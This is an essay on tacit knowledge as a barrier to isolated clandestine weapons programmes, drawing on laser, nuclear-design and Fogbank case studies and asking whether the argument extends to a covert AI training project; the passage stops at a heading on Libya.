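# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to isolated clandestine weapons programmes, and whether it would hold back a covert AI project

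## What tacit knowledge is, and the argument built on it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words, drawings or code, and perhaps cannot. For example, someone may be able to get an unreliable instrument to work but be unable to pass on that skill in a document. Sociologists of science use the idea to explain why one laboratory often fails to repeat what another has done. Writers on arms control have used it to argue that a state trying to build a nuclear or biological weapon in secret, without access to people who have done it before, may have every blueprint and still take far longer than it planned. A covert AI project, hidden because an international agreement forbids it, might have the same problem if training advanced AI takes similar know-how.

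### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who took up philosophy. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He wrote that people can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. He also gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist tilted at angle α and moving at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Cyclists don't work this out as they ride, and a learner who memorised the formula would still fall off.

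Polanyi had a political motive for developing the concept. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article on weapons of mass destruction in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, traces it to his fear for the freedom of science after attacks by states, above all Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia, and to his alarm at British proposals to plan research centrally. Polanyi reasoned that such personal knowledge could never belong to a government, so governments should leave science to scientists. The argument about weapons keeps part of this reasoning, since it also concerns something a state cannot obtain simply by ordering it.

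Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, using definitions from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), in which the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi applied Polanyi's idea to bomb designers. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can formulate in words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send by impersonal means such as a paper or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is what they have not formulated, and perhaps cannot, and so cannot send that way. On this definition, a published article and a top-secret drawing both count as explicit. Secrecy limits who sees the drawing, but a spy who photographs it can pass on the knowledge it contains.

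Know-how nearly always combines tacit and explicit knowledge. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied tacit knowledge since the early 1970s, argued in his first paper on the subject that this is true even of algebra. A teacher can set aside a week to teach the rules for solving equations, such as "change side, change sign" and "divide by the number in front of the x". Pupils also need to know that x is the same symbol in chalk and in print, and when it may stand for a different number. They pick that up without set lessons, by doing mathematics among people who already can.

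Thornton (2013) observes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Polanyi's slogan does not settle whether "cannot tell" means cannot now or cannot ever. The difference hardly matters in the first year of a secret weapons programme, but it matters a good deal over twenty years, because knowledge that experts have simply not written down may later appear in a manual.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

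Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted tacit knowledge by the reason why it stays unsaid.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say if they took the trouble, or if they realised that the listener needed it. For example, a host giving a visitor directions to her house might not mention that the street sign fell down years ago, because she has stopped noticing. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe how to do. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person acquires it by taking part in one. Riding a bicycle through traffic, for instance, takes a sense of what drivers and pedestrians expect of one another, which no list of rules quite captures.

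In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, and could do so for relational knowledge without much difficulty, a bit at a time. Nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. The three kinds usually occur together in one skill, and they feel alike to the learner, who in each case needs the company of somebody who has the knowledge. Collins thinks this is why nobody had distinguished them before. He also thinks Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it is (quoted in Kiesling 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*).

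Philosophers have disputed Collins's scheme. Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects collective tacit knowledge, arguing that the case for it confuses claims about logical necessity with factual claims about groups. Thornton objects that Collins shifts from what a person knows to the task itself. On this view, a robot might well ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, but that would not explain how a human cyclist's knowledge works.

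Little of this dispute bears on the weapons case, where the practical question is whether a newcomer can get the knowledge without meeting anyone who has it. Collins's later judgement of his own best-known study does bear on it. He decided that much of the know-how it described had been relational, the kind that is easiest to write down. Such knowledge can be a real barrier in a given year even if nothing fundamental makes it last.

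### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

That study is Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*. Early in 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first got a new type of gas laser working, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. It stayed secret until it was announced in 1970, after which many other laboratories wanted one. The device was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for items that any laser laboratory would have. Somebody who had built one before could assemble the simpler version in a few days.

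The case suited Collins because he could easily judge a laboratory's success by whether its laser worked. In the summer of 1971 he asked at each laboratory for the names of others, and found seven in Britain that had built or were building a TEA laser. He checked the list with a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searches of research grant applications and citations, none of which turned up another laboratory. He interviewed scientists at all seven, toured most of the apparatus, and later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

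Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from a place with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Collins mapped twelve such transfers of know-how. In four of them, someone went to work at the source for a time, on a fellowship or a student placement. Nearly all grew out of earlier dealings or acquaintance, and one depended on somebody having been best man at a wedding. Scientists often went home after one visit, built a laser that failed, and then telephoned or went back.

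It also mattered whom they visited. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a laser, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one. Even the successful builders could not always say what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor, a heavy electrical component, on the bench, which made the lead to the upper electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had been to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and they copied it. Source laboratories could also make an unimportant detail seem essential. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very exact machining, and a laboratory that tried this could not do it.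 Another British group shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins's evidence was twelve transfers of one device, and he warned that the set was untypical and probably favoured his thesis, because the field was new and the work was experimental. Concealment also complicates the result. Some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and early articles on the laser served more to claim priority than to instruct. Visits therefore supplied some knowledge that its holders could have written down but chose not to. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without contact, or even without reading the literature, and noted that one British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind Origin with the more advanced version.

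A later case illustrates how much contact it can take to pass on a difficult technique. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, keep ringing for an extraordinarily long time, and no Western laboratory could match the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow University group's attempt to do so. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, then had a Russian colleague in their laboratory for a week, and still failed. They succeeded in June 1999, after he had come back and worked with them for another week. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Their leader said they had mostly learned patience from their Russian colleague, who would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result, whereas they would have stopped after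 a morning. An Australian group reported that it had reproduced the result independently.

### Four things mistaken for tacit knowledge

A weapons programme may stall for other reasons that outsiders cannot distinguish from a lack of tacit knowledge. An analyst can separate these causes by asking whether supplying one missing thing, with everything else unchanged, would allow the programme to progress.

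Withheld knowledge is explicit knowledge that its holders keep secret. One way to distinguish it from tacit knowledge is to ask whether a team could do the work if it had every document its rivals possess, including classified ones. If it could, it lacks only secrets, which a spy or a leak could supply. If it would still be stuck, as the laser builders were with their preprints and reports, it lacks something the documents don't contain. But Collins counts kept secrets as a form of relational tacit knowledge, and Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, takes them as a sign of how ambiguous the boundary is. A trick that nobody has written down, but that an expert could explain in one sentence, falls in between. It works like tacit knowledge for a programme cut off from experts, because the documents don't contain it, but a programme that can bribe an expert can obtain it as it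 would a secret.

Testing whether missing materials are the obstacle takes a different trial, which is to give the team what it says it lacks and see whether it can proceed. The sapphire story shows how easily this trial can mislead. Western physicists could not rule out that the Russians simply had better crystals, so the Glasgow group tried a Russian crystal and got a poor reading from it after three weeks. That looked like proof that skill was the obstacle, until their Russian colleague checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had told them. The doubt about materials went away only when the group got high readings from a second Russian crystal and from an American one.

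Another possible cause is weak industry or weak institutions. A recipient needs a certain stock of skills, workshops and organisations before it can use technology it has bought, and economists call this its absorptive capacity. The thought experiment is to move the same people, with the same papers, to a country with good machine shops, reliable suppliers and plenty of technicians, but nobody who has ever worked on a weapon. If they now make progress, their own country's industry was holding them back. Much of this capacity is itself tacit knowledge, but of a more general kind. Dennis points out that nearly every technically minded man in 1930s America built and repaired his own radio, so the physicists who went to work on the atomic bomb could already solder, trace a fault and read a circuit diagram, although they had no experience of bombs.

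Bad management is the hardest of the four to see from a distance. A clean test of its effect would change only who directs the work and keep the same staff, documents and equipment. The United States came close to such a test. A government committee on uranium achieved little after the discovery of nuclear fission, and by Dennis's account real work began only in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee took over. The Army later put the project under General Leslie Groves, who had just built the Pentagon. The pace changed some years before any American knew how to build a bomb, so knowledge of bomb-building cannot explain the change.

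Failed programmes tend to have several of these problems at once. The rival explanations are hardest to separate for Libya, which bought nuclear equipment that hardly anyone there could have used.

### How know-how stops being tacit

Whether a skill counts as tacit can change over time. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles to high energies. His group published many papers on it, and he described it in his Nobel lecture, but builders elsewhere often could not make one work without one of his students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the time, hired a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington. Today a company can buy a far more sophisticated accelerator as industrial equipment.

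The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA many times over, went through the same change faster. At first, Dennis writes, each laboratory depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Manufacturers then built the method into a machine and sold it. A grant summary on Grantome for fieldwork by the sociologists Michael Lynch and Kathleen Jordan describes the sale of PCR as an easy-to-use "black box" to hospitals and forensic laboratories within a few years of its invention. Learning to use the machine takes far less time than learning the original technique.

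Collins lists four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Personal contact reveals what had not been obvious. Better science lets people notice and state something they had been doing without knowing it. A skill can stay tacit but spread until most people in the field have it. Finally, someone can package the procedure so that users no longer need the skill. The second and fourth are codification in the strict sense, which means turning know-how into instructions, software or standard equipment that a newcomer can use. An outsider can get everything that has been codified, but a skill that is merely common among practitioners is no use to someone who never meets one.

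For this reason Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that anyone who calls a piece of knowledge tacit should add for whom and when. This is good advice for judging secret programmes, because what was tacit to bomb builders in 1945 may not be tacit to a state with modern machine tools and simulation software. But PCR became a kit because thousands of laboratories wanted to pay for it, and no open market does the same for the skills peculiar to weapons. Those skills can even decay. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented.

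### The argument about secret programmes

Three nuclear terms recur in the debate. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, above the small proportion found in nature. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed so that the slightly lighter uranium-235 can be drawn off separately. A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device to find out whether and how well it works.

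Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop an illicit programme, but is likely to make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

1. Building the weapon takes tacit knowledge, in addition to documents, materials and money.
2. People get that knowledge by working with practitioners, or else they reinvent it by trial and error.
3. Secrecy and isolation cut a programme off from practitioners, and they also limit how much trial and error it can carry out.
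4. Therefore an isolated clandestine programme will be slower, costlier and more likely to fail than a programme with the same means that is in touch with experienced people.

Reinvention can be tedious without being especially hard. Carrigan describes how engineers in Iran's centrifuge programme had all the materials they needed and plenty of information, yet a good number of their machines destroyed themselves. The cause was a small lapse in how technicians handled parts during assembly, so trivial that no one had thought to stress it. The engineers found the cause themselves, after losing a number of machines and probably some weeks. Similar problems across the many stages of a weapons programme would lengthen the delay, but nothing in the episode suggests they would be insurmountable.

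The claim that people either learn a skill from practitioners or reinvent it omits a third option. As with PCR, they can wait until someone else has codified the skill and then buy the result. How much this weakens the argument depends on the technology and the decade. It should matter most for general industrial skills and least for skills that only weapons makers use.

More hangs on the claim that secrecy cuts contact, and it is the step I would expect to fail most often in practice.

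Carrigan found that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always staffed their programmes with their own citizens. In many cases a good part of the first generation had trained abroad before coming home, often under cover of a civil energy programme. The mass flight of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states, which Western governments feared in the 1990s, did not happen. A clandestine programme can therefore have staff who spent years working beside experienced people, so the argument from tacit knowledge applies fully only to programmes that are isolated as well as clandestine.

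Secrecy limits some kinds of trial and error much more than others. A nuclear test is hard to conceal, while a failed experiment in a closed workshop may never be noticed. Carrigan strengthens the argument by pointing out that staff who already have the tacit knowledge need fewer experiments and less spare material, which makes a programme easier to hide. A team without that knowledge must either learn slowly or risk being detected.

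However, the first bomb builders had nobody to learn from. They had extensive experience in physics and chemistry and enormous resources, but they invented everything particular to the weapon. Later entrants have the advantage of knowing that it can be done, even if they work in isolation. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it unless they already knew it worked. Dennis therefore calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay is valuable because it gives other governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure, but he does not estimate its length, and a one-year delay would call for very different policies from a ten-year delay.

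### Two more premises for AI

The record of weapons programmes does not show that the argument holds for AI. Frontier AI training, which produces models at or near the best current capability, takes large numbers of specialised chips as well as skilled staff. Suppose states agreed to restrain it and one of them set up a secret team, cut off from the normal exchange of people and ideas with other developers. The conclusion that this team would fall behind for lack of know-how requires two further premises.

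5. Frontier AI training depends on tacit knowledge that papers, published code and downloadable models do not supply.
6. A walled-off team could neither get that knowledge through its recruits nor reinvent it quickly by its own experiments.

Whether AI training depends on tacit know-how is an empirical question about present-day laboratories. There is some reason to doubt it, because software is an unusually explicit form of knowledge and, unlike a laser, can be copied without error. The claim about recruits and experiments depends on how the team is assembled and equipped. If a government hires engineers from leading companies before isolating the project, they bring their tacit knowledge with them, and it goes out of date only as fast as the field moves on. Trial and error may also be easier to hide, since a failed training run uses chip time and electricity but causes no explosion that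 a distant seismometer could record.

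## Nuclear weapon design: why documents were not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi made the fullest case that building a nuclear weapon takes knowledge that documents leave out. MacKenzie reprinted their article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) argues against a common opinion among defence scholars, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. That opinion is right if all the necessary knowledge is explicit, because documents held in libraries everywhere will survive anything short of social collapse. Much of the knowledge is explicit. Over half a century, official histories, leaks and ordinary physics publishing had permanently made public a good deal of what the weapons laboratories knew. The paper examines whether a team could build a weapon from that alone. It draws on the wartime work at Los Alamos, the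 New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, on the record of the countries that built a bomb later, and on interviews with designers about how they worked.

### From idea to object at Los Alamos

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the laboratory's first recruits five lectures that contained essentially the complete idea of the atomic bomb. Many physicists believed that little would remain to do once factories elsewhere had produced the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, guessed that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, provided for 43 people, including assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the technical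 staff numbered about 3,000.

Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site. Most of the rest, on MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, came from practical matters that had looked simple in advance. The physicists had expected to buy some of the hardware from the military but had to design it themselves. They hired an entomologist because he was used to handling very small samples. In 1944 new measurements forced them to abandon one of their planned weapons, and others had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

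The theorists also had trouble with the physics of fluid motion, which few of them knew well, and they treated it too formally. Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist in the subject, helped them. One account credits discussions with him for most of the simple intuitions that gave the group a physical understanding of the problem.

None of this proves that the missing knowledge was tacit. The physicists may only have lacked explicit knowledge already in metallurgy and engineering textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this possibility and think the history is evidence against it, but only tentatively, because the historians they relied on were not asking that question. Los Alamos is firmer evidence that turning a correct idea into a working device can take a great deal of work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's summary in The Independent was that technological skill had turned out to be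 as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

### What designers meant by judgment

Between 1989 and 1991 MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. Most came from Los Alamos or Livermore, the second American laboratory, in California. The interviewers had no security clearance and asked for none, so they discussed how designers worked, not what was inside any weapon.

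By then design had become routine, and some found it dull. The laboratories had always had the world's fastest computers, and a typical simulation program ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. But the designers said these programs did not capture what the wartime physicists had known by feel. They could not calculate a weapon's behaviour from basic physics, and their programs left out major pieces of it. One designer estimated that a program explained 95 percent of the phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

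Programmers therefore adjusted their programs until the output matched the results of past nuclear tests. A new prediction still almost never matched the measured result exactly, and designers thought it pretty good if the two were within 25 percent of each other. Even a model that matched a test might be badly wrong in other circumstances, because the test mostly measured the sum of everything that had happened in a very short time, and two different models might both fit that sum.

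The designers filled the gap with what they called judgment, a feel for what would work, which parts of a computer program to trust, and how much it mattered that a weapon had aged or that a factory had made a part slightly differently. They said that it grew over years of dealing with theory, programs, production and tests. One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Secrecy was no obstacle, since his readers would have had clearance, and he had every reason to succeed. This is the closest the article comes to a direct test of whether such knowledge can be written down, though it is only one man's report about one book.

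New designers learned judgment by working beside older ones, who also reviewed their results. A recruit who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful, and full training could take ten. Few people got that far. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s and no more than eighty at the peak, around 1976, while another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. A designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied life at Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears over the rest.

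Factories depended on unwritten skill too. Specifications were never exact enough for someone to reproduce a weapon from them alone, and workers learned to fill in what was missing. For one manufacturing step, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as a worker's eye. Parts often got nicked or scratched before assembly, and factories had to ask the designers which marks mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system.

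Many of these witnesses had an interest in stressing the role of judgment, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and one of their best arguments was that judgment decays without tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to exaggerate what their programs could do.

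The kind of weapon the interviewees had worked on is a bigger problem for the argument about secret programmes. Nearly all of them had spent their careers on small, light, highly refined warheads, whose designs leave little room for error. Older, bulkier weapons tolerate more error, since "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving", as one source put it. A state building its first bomb in secret could therefore do without much of the skill that takes ten years to learn. The interviews are better evidence about maintaining a superpower's arsenal than about a newcomer's chances of building a bomb.

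### Two attempts to copy a bomb that worked

A country with a full description of a working bomb needs more than materials and factories to build one. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki.

The Soviet Union had detailed documents on the atomic bomb but nobody who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos who had worked on central parts of the design, gave a Soviet courier a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Later that year the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design effort, and a few colleagues he trusted. They already had their own design under way but decided that a copy would be safer. They tested the copy in 1949, four years after they received the documents,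 which was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original.

Khariton at first asked for 70 people for his design centre and had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The scientists had little experience of mass production, and in 1948 a general who was also a mechanical engineer came in to run that side of the project. The device they built was very close to the American one, though those involved did not regard it as identical.

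Khariton may have understated how much the spies helped, since he had led the project and had little reason to exaggerate their share of the credit. A team working from stolen papers also has a motive to repeat every measurement, however well it understands the papers, because it cannot be sure that they are accurate. The papers, together with the official history that the American government published in 1945, saved effort by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer lines of work at once. But copying from a correct description still took thousands of people and years of experiments, which is hard to explain if the description contained nearly everything the team needed.

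More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and by agreement most of the written records stayed in America. When Britain began its own project in 1947, the veterans helped to compile a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs remembered the most and, unlike his colleagues, had also taken documents with him.

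The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but their practical knowledge was patchier. Even twenty people spread across the laboratory had not taken part in all its work, and someone who knows what a finished part should look like may not know how to make it. Nobody in the group knew how to carry out certain basic operations with plutonium. They had to repeat the experiments whose numerical results were in American files. They also changed the design twice, the first time over a safety concern, so the bomb they tested in October 1952 was not the copy they had intended. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them were working on the weapon.

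MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for these and other programmes:

| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Extensive contact with earlier designers | Set out to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
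| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The later programmes all took longer than the first, although their staff knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But the years in the table don't measure how hard design was, because each country also had to build the plants that made its plutonium or enriched uranium. Those plants typically took far more money and people than weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and decline to draw any conclusion about how many months or years design takes.

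The British and Soviet cases also fit poorly with the simplest version of the argument, that contact with practitioners mattered most. Britain had twenty experienced scientists but took a year longer than the Soviet Union. It was probably slower because its project had less priority and money, which may have outweighed the scientists' experience. Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while British departments held on to skilled staff whom the bomb project wanted, and Britain had less to spend on making plutonium.

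China's experience shows how little formal contact can teach. Soviet engineers trained thousands of Chinese in nuclear work, but Chinese scientists remembered the visiting weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". After the experts withdrew in 1960, the Chinese found useful data among papers that two of the designers had shredded badly. The Chinese programme still succeeded, as the Soviet and French ones had, without anyone who had helped to build a bomb before, though reinvention was slow and took large staffs each time.

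Newcomers had less trouble with the hydrogen bomb. Of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, three made the step faster than the Americans had. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident in explicit knowledge at this stage. Much of the tacit knowledge a newcomer needs therefore seems to be for building its first weapon.

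### Livermore's failures

Livermore opened in September 1952. Its cleared staff could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data, and there was no formal security barrier between the two laboratories, but poor relations made it harder to work face to face. Only a small minority of Livermore's new staff had designed a weapon. The core was a group of about forty people from Berkeley, around twenty of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates.

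Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. A year later, the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

Livermore's failures do not show that documents are useless without people, because Livermore was not trying to build what the documents described. It had decided not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two devices were novel designs that it apparently hoped would lead to smaller weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the failures partly to this decision, and the record of other countries suggests that it explains a good deal. When their article appeared in 1995, every foreign programme that had tested a weapon seemed to have succeeded at the first attempt, including those with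 far less access to earlier work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this looks at first sight like evidence against their argument. Foreign teams had spent so much on their plutonium or uranium that they took great care to make the first explosion work, whereas Livermore could draw on the national stock and used that freedom to try new designs.

The failures support the narrower conclusion that full access to another laboratory's results did not enable a mostly inexperienced group to see that its own new ideas would not work. Experienced designers sometimes made the same mistake, which is why they wanted tests. Livermore is also the only case here in which the design team never had to wait for fissile material. The laboratory took thirty months from its opening to its first success, with the support of a rich government and a working weapons industry.

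### A bomb on paper

In the spring of 1964, four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth. Pentagon officials wanted to know how many more might follow. To find out, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts. The lab chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources.

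The physicists began in the university library, and material published under President Eisenhower's scheme to spread peaceful nuclear energy proved especially helpful. Whenever they wanted a test, they wrote out exactly what they would do, and an intermediary passed the description to weapons designers whose names they never learned. The designers calculated the result and sent it back. After three years of part-time work, the physicists handed in a design in 1967. A Livermore designer eventually told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium or uranium, not know-how.

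The experiment does show that capable physicists can recover the design of a first bomb from public sources. By the 1990s, undergraduates at Princeton and MIT had also reportedly drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. A state could do better than three people working part-time, since it could have put hundreds of specialists on the problem. The secret of the bomb is therefore not a matter of clever physics.

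MacKenzie and Spinardi don't think so, however, and most of the difficulties they describe come after the design is drawn. The British veterans of 1947 started with a clearer idea of a working bomb than the three physicists ended with, and they still needed five more years. Nobody cast, machined or assembled anything to the Nth Country design, or had to judge whether a faulty part was good enough.

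The arrangement for tests also gave the three physicists help that an isolated state would lack. People who had designed real weapons supplied the results, which spared the physicists the broken equipment, ambiguous readings and wasted months that experiments usually involve. This was contact with practitioners, though of a very restricted kind. A practitioner also gave the final verdict on their design. An isolated team would have to judge its own design, and might have to risk a nuclear test to be sure it was sound.

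The tacit-knowledge barrier is most in doubt for a deliberately crude weapon. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, argued that a small group with stolen plutonium or uranium could build one with ordinary equipment. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which concluded that terrorists might succeed, but only with help from people with direct experience in several fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nobody can rule out such a shortcut. No one is known to have tried it.

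### What uninvention would mean

If the judgment needed to design nuclear weapons is held by people, a country can lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention, and it would require a halt in weapons work lasting perhaps two generations. A state that then wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of the practice, even if it had every diagram and report from the original programme.

The paper hedges this claim heavily. The new team would know the task was possible, could find some of the skills in civil nuclear power and other military work, and might take a simpler route than earlier programmes did. The paper compares tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. The delay would matter most if other governments were watching, because they might discover the attempt before it succeeded. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium would still be necessary,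 as would governments that didn't want the bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that a country might accidentally uninvent nuclear weapons while still holding them. The United States had stopped nuclear testing by the time they wrote, as it had for three years from 1958. Interviewees remembered that confidence in the computer programs had grown during that earlier pause as senior staff left. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the programs had severely underestimated one effect of ageing on the weapons. In 1993, when 22 leading current and former members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future, one predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons. Gusterson (2005) found that the laboratories were training a new generation to look after weapons it could not test. Even a change of glue in an ageing warhead could alarm the design teams.

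### Fogbank

The United States did lose one weapons skill, though in manufacture rather than design. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. Factories made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the government began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

The official inquiry into what went wrong was *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The old production buildings had closed in the 1990s, and the NNSA had dismantled all but a small pilot plant.

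The agency knew about the problem and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the plant's funding to other weapons, and resumed the next year on a smaller scale than planned. The agency had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

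In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on a substitute material, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

People disagreed about what the Fogbank episode showed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an agency spokesman denied that the department had lost its crucial skills, although its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had tried for several years to duplicate the material and failed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, took GAO's findings as proof of mismanagement rather than missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*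 cited a 2009 Los Alamos article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", and concluded that the laboratories had only needed to give the work some emphasis.

GAO's findings are consistent with both readings. GAO states plainly that the agency no longer knew how to make the material. The agency had foreseen this loss, but poor management turned it into a late delivery, and GAO noted that the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. Some of the lost knowledge may have been tacit only in the sense Collins calls relational, meaning that better records might have preserved it.

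The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank in less than twenty years, despite having money, laboratories and a functioning weapons industry. Recovering it cost tens of millions of dollars and caused a year's delay. A state running a secret programme would have a harder time if it had never made the material and could not ask anyone who had, but the Fogbank case is not enough to calculate how much harder.

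### Irreversible disarmament

Later writers on disarmament treat uninvention as a matter of degree. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear arsenal as the product of a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. If a government stops funding and staffing that system and training people to run it, the system begins to decay and becomes steadily harder to rebuild. The gradual loss of tacit knowledge is part of this decay.

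Ritchie starts from a scale that David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo proposed in 2011, which ranks disarmed states by how costly and difficult rearming would be. It runs from states that have taken their weapons apart but kept the components and everything else to states that have given up the weapons and all means of producing them. Ritchie would extend the scale, because a state with nuclear-powered submarines or a mature civil nuclear industry could rearm more easily than one without either. He says his account is partly speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed, though South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal, comes closest.

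He does not expect any point on the scale to be final. He thinks a disarmed state would probably get the bomb if it wanted it badly enough to ignore the time, difficulty and cost.

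## Libya: equipment without people able to use it

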